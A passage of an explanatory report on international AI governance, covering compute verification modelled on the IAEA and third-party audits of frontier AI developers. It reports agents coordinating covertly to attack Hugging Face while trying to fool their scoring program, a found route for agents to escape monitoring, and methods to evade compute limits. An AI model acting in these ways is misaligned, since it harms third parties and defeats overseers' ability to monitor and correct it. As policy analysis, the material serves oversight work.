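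Trump's position is compatible with an incident channel, because it gives other countries no vote on what American companies may build and either side can stop using it. Shared limits on models would be much harder to reconcile with his statements, because they are a form of control even if only two governments set them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. But Chan considered a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US government further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

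A bilateral deal would also leave out countries already harmed by AI incidents. Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The arrangement announced in September would not require the US government to warn Australia about another such breach.

### A body led by one power

China launched its World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. At an AI conference in Shanghai that month, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. He also offered to help developing countries build their AI capabilities, and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations at the conference, most of them in the Global South.

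A body founded by one government can open quickly, because that government can supply money, staff and a building before the members have agreed on much. Even if the members have equal votes, a state that pays most of the bills does not need a formal veto, because it can withhold money from projects it dislikes. Many governments may accept that in return for practical help. Free models and training are immediately useful to a country without its own AI industry, while a seat in a future inspectorate may never materialise.

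Oversight is harder to organise in this way than aid, because American officials would doubt a Chinese-led body's finding that a Chinese model was safe, and Chinese officials would doubt an American body's verdict on ChatGPT.

In May, OpenAI suggested a body that the United States would lead and China would join. This would avoid a split into two camps, but China would have to accept American leadership while the United States restricts China's supply of chips, and the Trump administration would have to lead the sort of institution it rejects. OpenAI has a commercial interest in who writes the rules, since it would have to follow them.

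### The states and people not in the room

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados and co-host of the Bridgetown summit, complained that small states often have no chance to contribute to rules that affect them. The first signatories of the Paris call illustrate her point, since none of the six states is poor and Sierra Leone, whose leader attended, was not among them. Ten companies signed but only four other organisations, all specialist bodies (LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French think tank Ifri). The list included no trade union, consumer association or civil rights group.

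Supporters of small founding groups can reply that only a few governments can restrain the leading developers, and that others may join later. The number of states behind the Paris call roughly tripled within two weeks. The September Call had a broader membership from the start, including Kenya and South Africa. But countries that join late usually find the definitions and test methods already in place, and changing a standard is harder than helping to write it. Governments can also argue that civil society doesn't need a seat because they represent their citizens and technical talks need specialists. This argument supports a small drafting group better than it supports leaving the public out of decisions about how much risk to accept.

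The UN wants to give every country a seat. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at its first Global Dialogue on AI in July had never taken part in a discussion on AI before. But expertise is very unevenly spread. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Guterres has proposed a fund to build this capacity, with initial pledges of about three billion dollars, but the Bridgetown declaration named no donors.

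Mottley also proposed a safeguard that does not require joining any body. When her government buys access to an AI model, she wants the contract to say that the government can switch the model off in an emergency. She thinks a developer should pay if its agent hacks a bank in Barbados. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and little bargaining power against a large AI company, but several Caribbean governments buying together would have more.

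There is also a technical reason to involve more countries in writing the tests. Vukosi Marivate, a computer scientist at the University of Pretoria and a member of the UN's scientific panel, said in Bridgetown that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. If the founders test a model only in English, French and Chinese, they may approve safeguards that fail when someone makes the same dangerous request in another language.

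## How an international body would check compliance

Most proposals for verifying an agreement on frontier AI borrow from the IAEA, whose inspectors check that countries with civilian nuclear programmes are not diverting material to weapons. The IAEA's methods carry over fairly well to the chips and data centres that AI needs, but much less well to the models.

### How the IAEA checks a state

The state first declares its nuclear sites to the IAEA and sends an itemised list of the material at each one. Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that the list gives the material's type, quantity, exact location and form (such as pellets, powder or gas), and any changes since the last report.

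Inspectors then visit the site, count and measure the material, and compare their results with the state's accounts, much as a shop does at a stocktake. Suppose that a plant had 500 kilograms of enriched uranium in January, received 200 during the year and shipped out 150. It should have 550 in December. If the inspectors find only 540, the plant has to explain the missing ten kilograms, which may be a measuring error, residue in the pipes or a theft. (These numbers are invented.)

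Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved the nuclear material. The IAEA also takes environmental samples and studies satellite images, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Its analysts keep a database, updated automatically twice a day, of news reports, trade announcements and scientific papers. About once a year the agency uses all this evidence to reach a conclusion about each state. A government that lies in its declaration therefore has to make the lie fit both the inspectors' measurements and the public record.

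If the agency cannot resolve a discrepancy, the matter goes to its Board of Governors, where states vote. In November 2025 the board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to call on Iran to give inspectors full access. Russia and China voted against, according to Qazinform's *IAEA urges wider access in Iran as Tehran rejects new resolution*. The board can also refer a state to the UN Security Council.

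### The same steps for AI

Krawec looked for AI counterparts to 24 IAEA tools and judged how technically and politically feasible each would be. She discussed three in detail. A public database of research papers, company announcements and chip shipments is the most feasible, because researchers could build one without the consent of governments or companies. Voluntary disclosure comes next. Frontier developers already publish documents called system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks, but the developers decide what to include. She gave her lowest rating to compulsory lists of the hardware in each data centre.

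The low rating reflects political obstacles more than technical ones. Data centre operators know which chips they have, but no international body has the power to demand a list of them. An AI inspectorate would therefore struggle to get the kind of declaration that IAEA inspections start from.

Inspectors would learn less from a complete list of hardware than they do from a list of uranium. Highly enriched uranium worries other governments wherever it is, but the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions one week and to train a forbidden model the next. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore propose that companies declare how they use large clusters of chips as well as who owns them. They define "large" as thousands of advanced chips working for several months.

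Inspectors would have to establish whether the declared work took place as described, whether it followed the rules, whether the declared data centres also did other work, and whether anyone has an undeclared data centre. A government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest check, so inspectors would need to do all four well.

Checking for undeclared work resembles the uranium stocktake. For example, the owner of a data centre with 20,000 chips might declare enough work to keep 17,000 of them busy. If power meters on the machines suggest that all 20,000 were running, the owner has to explain what the other 3,000 were doing.

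Inspectors could repeat parts of a declared training run to check that it took place as described. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors would pick a few intervals and rerun the training for each one, starting from the saved copy and using the same data and code. If the developer has told the truth, each result should closely match the next saved copy. Ansari considers this method plausible but thinks it still needs research.

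Nuclear arms control offers no real precedent for measuring how dangerous an AI model is. To enforce a Cold War treaty that banned a class of missiles, experts built a detector that told missile types apart by the neutrons they gave off. Inspectors from either side could check the reading against an agreed standard. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nobody has a comparable instrument for detecting what harm an AI model might do. Inspectors would have to rely on evaluations, and experts may disagree about what the results mean.

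### Why chips are easier to observe than software

Few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and that three firms supply the special memory the chips need. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage thinks having so few suppliers makes the supply of chips much easier to monitor than the supply of nuclear technology.

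A large training run also leaves physical traces. It uses a lot of electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat, and the cooling equipment is often visible from above. Software leaves no such traces. A model's weights fit on portable drives, and an inspector would find nothing missing after someone copied them.

For similar reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres later.

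### What each method can find

The methods differ in how much cooperation they need. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* divides them into those that work from outside a country, those that need its consent, and those that depend on rules about the hardware. The readiness ratings below follow Ansari, except those for satellites (Koopmanschap and Barten) and whistleblowers (Baker and colleagues).

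| Method | What it can show | What could defeat it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Smaller sites, hidden cooling | Usable now for large sites |
| Electricity data | Heavy, constant demand | Other industries with the same pattern | Usable now for a rough search |
| Site inspection | Whether declared chips are there and intact | Refusal of entry, undeclared sites | Usable now |
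| Chip registry | Who owns each new chip | Smuggling, chips sold before it began | Near term |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Specialised equipment that fakes the signal | Near term, using software |
| Metering on the chip | How much computing a chip has done | Tampering, sabotage at the factory | Needs years of development |
| Whistleblowers | Any kind of violation | A small, loyal staff | Usable now, but effectiveness unclear |

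Satellites can identify data centres only above a certain size. Koopmanschap and Barten measure a site's size in H100s, 2022 Nvidia chips that researchers use as a standard unit. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. A 1,000-chip site's cooling equipment could be mistaken for a hospital's or a supermarket's. A hundred chips fit inside a 12-metre container. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do better than published research.

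Whether a site of 10,000 chips matters depends on where the agreement sets its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compared proposals that would prohibit training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. An H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so 10,000 of them would pass the lowest limit in about three days and the highest in about eight years. A low limit would therefore be much harder to police, because a violator could exceed it using a site too small for satellites to detect reliably.

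Electricity records are also more useful for finding large data centres than small ones. One estimate is that there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough to investigate one by one. Investigators would have to rule out cryptocurrency mines and some factories, which also use power at a steady rate. Millions of ordinary businesses each use about as much electricity as a 100-kilowatt data centre.

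A chip registry would record each new chip from manufacture to disposal, but it would help less with chips already sold. The research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A tenth of those would be enough to build a cluster of 100,000 chips. Hiding a cluster that large would be difficult, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule it out.

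A server at a known location can check where a chip is by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than a million dollars over several years. The check does not show what the chip is doing.

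Metering on the chip would at least partly fill that gap. The H100 already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and the chip's owner can get at them through its built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Even if chipmakers started today, a treaty could not depend on it before about 2032.

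Ansari argues that a breakable meter would be good enough if tampering left marks that inspectors could find later. A government with a good laboratory could open up and alter a few chips, but altering thousands would be far too expensive. Ansari worries more about sabotage at the factory, since a single hidden flaw could affect every chip in a production run.

Whistleblowing requires no new technology and has exposed secret programmes before. Defectors revealed that the Soviet Union was developing biological weapons in breach of a treaty that had no inspections. Baker and colleagues propose a confidential channel for staff to report violations of the agreement, with protection against retaliation by their own government. Its effectiveness is hard to predict because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Whistleblowers are least likely to come forward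 at small sites, which employ fewer people and are also the hardest to detect by satellite.

### What counting chips would miss

An inspectorate that knew where every large cluster was and what it was being used for could still miss a dangerous model, because changing a capable model takes few chips. Ansari reports that further training typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing that went into the original model. A thief could therefore remove a stolen model's safeguards without using a large data centre. Some developers also publish their weights, which lets others change the models without stealing them, and the developers cannot recall the weights afterwards.

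A developer could also use a large model to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. If the rules cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, the developer could keep the large model private and sell the small one, which has many of the same abilities but falls below the limit.

Developers could also evade the rules by splitting up the training. Ansari describes a calculation based on BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train. In theory, its developers could have divided the work into 58 runs of 10²² operations, each with a different cloud provider and each too small to report. Companies have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up with the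 largest ones.

Inspection would also get harder over time, because better training methods let developers reach the same level of ability with less computing. To keep covering a particular danger, an agreement would have to keep lowering its computing limit, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden data centres would fail sooner than the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of known sites.

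Baker and colleagues accept that no inspectorate could hold back a given AI ability forever. They think it should monitor the most advanced models so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. An agreement with that aim only needs to detect the largest projects. A permanent ban on some kind of model would require detecting much more, which current methods cannot do.

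Counting chips also does little about accidents at sites inspectors already know about. A complete register of OpenAI's chips would have given no warning of the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Inspecting without taking secrets

Governments often suspect that inspectors are spies. On 15 November 2026 Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the IAEA probably wanted to visit bombed nuclear sites to assess how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). His accusation may be an excuse, but inspectors do see things an enemy could use.

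The problem is greater with AI, because an inspector could leave with a copy of the model. A study of American nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz reviewed, found that sharing more complex technologies required more trust, since each side risked exposing sensitive information. The United States and China have little of that trust.

Baker and colleagues argue that states could tell each other where their large data centres are, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their nuclear weapon bases. What the data centres contain is more sensitive and harder to share, so researchers have looked for ways to test a model without seeing it.

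One option is a computer that both sides have examined and neither can secretly alter. The developer loads the model, the inspectorate loads its test, and the computer releases only the result. In the earlier example of the fifty practice networks, the inspectorate would learn that the model had failed, but not how it worked. The developer would not see the test and so could not prepare the model for it.

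Some chips already have a similar feature called confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted and lets only an approved program use it. Ansari considers it better suited to limited checks on one chip than to following a full training run across hundreds or thousands of chips. It also requires both sides to trust the chip's manufacturer, and American and Chinese officials might each suspect a hidden flaw in the other country's chips.

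Baker and colleagues therefore suggest separate devices that both governments have inspected. Some would record the data passing between chips, and others would measure power use. The devices could work with chips that the inspectorate does not trust, but engineers have yet to build and test much of this equipment.

Governments may object even if the technology keeps their secrets. An outside authority can switch off a chip that needs its regular permission to run, and few states would give a foreign government that power. One proposal would instead require the consent of most or all of a group of governments. Armies would resist letting inspectors examine their drones more than letting them into a data centre. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, found that detailed rules for mobile devices with AI, such as weapons, face severe political obstacles.

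### Detection without a response

Inspectors can establish that a state has broken an agreement, but they cannot force the state to comply. The IAEA investigates and reports, and its member states and the Security Council decide what to do. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) examines three cases in which that decision mattered more than the inspection.

In the first case, whistleblowers revealed a secret Iranian nuclear programme in the early 2000s. Inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, and the IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council. After sanctions and negotiations, Iran agreed to limit its programme and accept extensive inspections under a deal that took effect in 2016. The United States withdrew two years later because its new president, Donald Trump, thought the deal was too lenient on Iran.

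A similar body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), monitors the ban on chemical weapons. When it found in 2021 that Syria had broken the ban, it suspended some of the country's rights as a member. Russia supported Syria and could use its veto, so the Security Council took no stronger action.

Three years later the United States accused Russia itself of using chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed sanctions, but the OPCW opened no official investigation. The United States and China could likewise use their Security Council vetoes to shield their AI companies.

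Brundage, who also worked on the study by Baker and colleagues, draws a similar lesson from the bombing of Iran. He supports an AI body like the IAEA and thinks it should have access to the largest data centres and a reputation for neutrality. The IAEA largely had both access and a reputation for neutrality in its own work, and hardly anyone disputed its main findings, but Iran was being bombed as Brundage wrote, despite the agency's inspections there.

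He also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure how much uranium Iran had enriched but could not tell whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb, and the American and Israeli governments disagreed about that. In AI, inspectors might know all about a company's data centre and still not notice that staff had turned off a safety feature because it slowed them down.

The attacks also ended much of the monitoring. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, but the first strikes prevented an inspection planned for the next day, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Inspectors have still not seen the plant. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025. The agency now says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of its declared material, which is different from having evidence of diversion.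 Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that the board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, for the first time in twenty years. By mid-November the inspectors were still waiting for access.

Diplomacy of this kind needs time. The 2016 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon, so that other governments could respond if it broke its promises. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours or even minutes, though he stresses that nobody knows yet. If he is right, an inspectorate that reports to a board every few months would be too slow for such changes, and states would have to agree beforehand who could act on its findings at once.

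## What an AI safety audit examines

Inspectors have to examine a company itself to find out whether its staff have switched off a safety feature, because they can't learn this from the location of its chips. An auditor can examine the model, the developer's practices, and the accuracy of its public statements. Good results in one area are little evidence of good results in the others, since a company may test a model thoroughly and then keep it on a poorly guarded server.

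### The model, the developer and its claims

Auditors test the model, for example with the fifty practice networks described earlier. They also examine how the developer protects the model's weights from theft, what employees may do with unreleased models, and how staff respond to an incident. Finally, they check the developer's claims against the records. If a company has announced that outside experts spent three weeks trying to get round its safeguards, the auditor asks for the contract, the logs and the experts' own conclusions.

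*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", combined with an evaluation of the developers' "systems and practices against relevant standards". Both require "deep, secure access to non-public information". Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they stand to benefit if the field grows. But the definition usefully excludes two weaker exercises that a company might call an audit: its own internal review, and a test by outsiders who see only what customers see.

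Under these proposals, auditors would cover deliberate misuse, behaviour the developer did not intend, and the theft of models and data or tampering with them. They would also cover harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence.

They also warn against mistaking a correct finding about one part of a company for a finding about the whole, which they call an abstraction error. For example, a company may secure the service its customers use but not the servers that store the model's weights. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested. Similarly, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry out the same task as an agent if other software splits it into small steps.

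### One audit from start to finish

Suppose that the company whose model broke into seven of the fifty practice networks has since added safeguards. It now states publicly that the model gets into only two, which is within the limit, and an auditor checks this before release. (The company and its figures are invented, but the stages follow Brundage and colleagues.)

The auditor and the company first agree on the scope. The audit will cover the model due for release, the risk of cyberattacks, and the company's handling of the model over the past six months. It will not cover biological weapons, so a clean report would give no information about that risk. The contract lets the auditor widen the scope if something unexpected turns up, so that the company can't keep a problem out of the audit by negotiating a scope that excludes it.

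The auditor then needs a standard, which here is the limit of two networks plus the company's own rule that its head of security must approve any internet connection for an unreleased model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are not yet any generally accepted criteria for frontier AI detailed enough to audit against. An auditor may therefore have to rely heavily on the company's own promises. The auditor writes down the tests and the pass mark before seeing any results, which makes it harder to change them later to fit the results.

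The auditor then asks for access to the model with and without its safeguards, and for the logs of earlier tests, a record of who has used the model, and interviews with staff. If the company refuses a request without good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

The evidence contradicts the company's public statement. The logs show that staff ran the test six times and published the best result. In an interview, an engineer mentions that her team connected the model to the internet before the head of security approved it, and network records show that the connection lasted nine days.

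The auditor also confirms that it has the same model the company plans to release, then independently tests it on fifty networks the company has never seen. The model gets into two of them in ordinary use, and five when the testers disguise the attack as a series of harmless-looking requests.

The draft findings are that the model fails the standard, that the published result was misleading, and that the company broke its own rule. The company now has a right of reply. It proves that the machine was offline for four of the nine days, and the auditor corrects the figure from nine days to five. It also objects that no real attacker would be so patient. The auditor disagrees, keeps the finding and records the objection.

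The company's board receives the full report, including its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The public gets a summary that leaves out the details of the successful attack, and the auditor confirms that this summary is fair. After the company has strengthened its safeguards, the auditor repeats the test so that others don't have to rely on the company's word that it has fixed the problem. The repeat test uses another new set of networks because the company could have trained the model on the previous set.

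### What each kind of access allows

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe levels of auditor access using names adapted from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the system's inner workings, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access is full access to the system, including its weights, its internal calculations and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further). Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and uses the system, such as source code, training data and internal test results.

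An auditor who can only send queries may prove that a model has a dangerous ability, for example by getting it to write a working attack program. The auditor cannot prove that the model lacks such an ability, because a thousand refusals show only that those thousand requests failed, and the number of possible requests is practically unlimited.

It can also be unclear whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter that blocks certain requests and answers. An auditor who tests a version without safeguards can find out what a user might obtain by getting round them, and should use that result to estimate the worst case.

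Internal documents and interviews let auditors learn things about the developer that they could not learn by querying the model. For example, auditors can compare a written policy with records of what staff decided, or find out whether a company published all its test results or only the favorable ones.

An auditor with access to a model's weights can look for abilities that training has hidden rather than removed. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers almost entirely undid a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples. This white-box access also allows stronger attacks, because the auditor can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output and use this to find inputs that make the model fail. These inputs are often gibberish that no human tester would think of typing. Training records show the data and methods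 used to build the model, and records of computing use may reveal other models that the company has not mentioned.

Studying a model's inner workings could in principle provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. If the model's internal calculations did not distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, the model would be unlikely to treat them differently. But they concede that the methods for reading these calculations are imperfect.

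*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for starting with queries because they show how the actual system behaves, work on any type of model, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more. The two papers are therefore closer than they first appear, and the right level of access depends on the claim being tested. Queries may be enough to show that a product gives dangerous medical advice. A company's claim that its model cannot help anyone build a weapon is much broader, and testing it requires deeper access. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, since readers need to know this to interpret a result.

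### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and method into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The dates and costs they give are rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | What the audit involves | What it cannot detect | Readiness and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A time-bounded audit of one system, typically lasting a few weeks; queries to several versions and a limited amount of non-public information | Abilities that are hard to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, deliberate concealment | Possible now; $300,000 to $600,000 |
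| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months of work on one or more systems and on company practices; grey-box access, extensive internal documents, staff interviews, some continuous monitoring | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, long-running concealment, secret training runs | Early to mid-2026, with investment; $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Oversight lasting several years; white-box access, more continuous monitoring, authority to examine any area of concern | Extremely sophisticated deception, tampering in the hardware supply chain | Possibly early 2027; several million dollars a year |
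| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous verification designed to detect active deception, with a full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Completely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027; several million dollars a year |

The biggest difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At AAL-1 and AAL-2, auditors can catch mistakes and carelessness, but they are unlikely to catch a company that sets out to deceive them. From AAL-3 upwards, they also look for deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

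AAL-4 would give "treaty-grade" confirmation of a company's risks. It could be used, for example, to check that American and Chinese developers both follow an agreed safety standard. If rival governments need that level of assurance, current auditing is far from providing it.

### What outsiders have examined so far

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test some models before release, which covers one stage of an audit. Brundage and colleagues report that these tests found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. Most outside evaluators could only query the models, but some government testers also saw internal documents and the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers take part voluntarily, and outside assessments generally focus much more on models than on how companies are run.

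The best-documented investigation of an incident is the one into the attack on Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how humans might lose control of AI, spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions agreed with OpenAI beforehand, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions.

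The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Until then, people had believed one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Many of the agents had received impossible hacking exercises and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them.

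OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of the agents' activity, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this material was incomplete, OpenAI provided almost 1,200 transcripts from a broader search. To check for remaining gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for each sender's transcript. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Other auditors could use the same method to check whether a company has handed over everything relevant.

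The investigation also had serious limits. OpenAI had shut down the main model, so the investigators could not test it. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. METR warned that these agents made errors, and it could not rule out that they had lied. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the published text, but METR said it had noted any omission that was important to its conclusions.

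The agreed scope left out OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes, the training of the models and any wider pattern of similar incidents. The findings therefore give a strong account of what the agents did during one week in July, but explain much less about why OpenAI failed to prevent it. The Decoder reported that METR has called for deeper investigations of serious incidents, in which outsiders could run the models involved and analyse the training data.

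Another exercise at OpenAI that summer did examine one of the company's safeguards, its system for monitoring agents. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood had access to code, documents and some technical staff. They found several weaknesses, including a way for agents to escape monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had fixed the faults in the safeguards it was using, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers had not verified the fixes. The public got only a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently reveal what OpenAI had taken out of it.

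### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Later that month, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that includes a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and an evaluator who only runs tests would satisfy its wording.

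Anthropic acted first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reported that the team had six members, who were given company computers and a place to work. Their access was almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic could not veto the publication of their risk analysis.

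On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will look for signs that models might secretly work against their developers, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in connection with OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Depending on the task, they will receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

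Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. An evaluator with general access can come across problems that nobody thought to put in the contract, which an evaluator with access for only one task would probably not see.

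Companies and evaluators have found it harder to agree on publication than on access. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major cuts.

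In a separate study of Anthropic, METR reviewed internal data, interviewed staff and concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the missing details could help others speed up too. That may be true, but without those details, outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

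Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. OpenAI dismissed three staff members in the autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). An audit contract could prevent such disputes by stating what employees may tell the auditor.

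### The danger of letting auditors in

Deep access, like international inspection, raises the worry that secrets may leak. An auditor could take a company's methods to a competitor, and each additional person with access to the weights gives a thief another target.

Casper and colleagues propose three types of protection. Technical protection could let auditors run their programs on the developer's servers and receive the results without being able to copy the model. They could first prepare these programs on a mock version. Physical protection means bringing auditors to a secure room at the company, much as IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites. Legal protection includes confidentiality agreements and penalties for breaking them.

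Casper and colleagues think these measures could make the risk comparable to the one companies already accept from their own staff. Employees may even be the greater danger, because AI companies regularly recruit from each other. The comparison is reasonable for trade secrets, but an auditor who can request enough internal calculations may be able to reconstruct the model's weights from them. Researchers are still working out how to prevent this without blocking useful tests.

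Brundage and colleagues add that a company can divide sensitive material among several auditors, so that none sees all of it. The secure environment should also hide the auditor's tests from the company. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried software and chips that protect both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

According to Reuters, the measures under discussion for embedded evaluators include having company employees watch them work and barring them from working at two companies at once. Supervision might prevent theft, but staff may be less frank in an interview if a colleague is listening. None of these safeguards can resolve every dispute over publication, because the information a company most wants to protect may be what readers need to judge the risk.

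### Models that change between audits

Financial auditors usually report once a year, but a frontier model may change every month, in which case an annual audit would examine only one version in twelve. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous when the company connects it to new tools, relaxes a filter or changes its standing instructions. Brundage and colleagues warn that some of an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. OpenAI was already expanding its monitoring system while researchers studied it during the summer review.

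They therefore recommend auditing different parts of a company on different schedules. Auditors could examine its management and safety culture once or twice a year. A new training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor the model's settings and behaviour and alert the auditor to important changes.

The auditor would also state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, such as the version of the model and the safeguards in use. If the company changed one of them, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower level until the auditor had reviewed the system again. Deciding which changes count is difficult. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions should not cancel a certificate, while adding internet access probably should, and there is no agreed rule yet for the many cases in between.

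Even frequent audits can miss a model that the public never sees. A company may use its newest model for research, or give internal tools wider permissions than its commercial product has. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so an audit of products awaiting release would not have covered it.

To find such models, auditors could take the same inventory of computing power that inspectors might take at a data centre. Brundage and colleagues consider this technically difficult, and auditors at the lower assurance levels would have to trust the company's figures. The inventory would also miss a disabled safety feature or a stolen copy of the weights, which auditors would have to learn about from access logs or staff.

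## How auditors are chosen, paid and supervised

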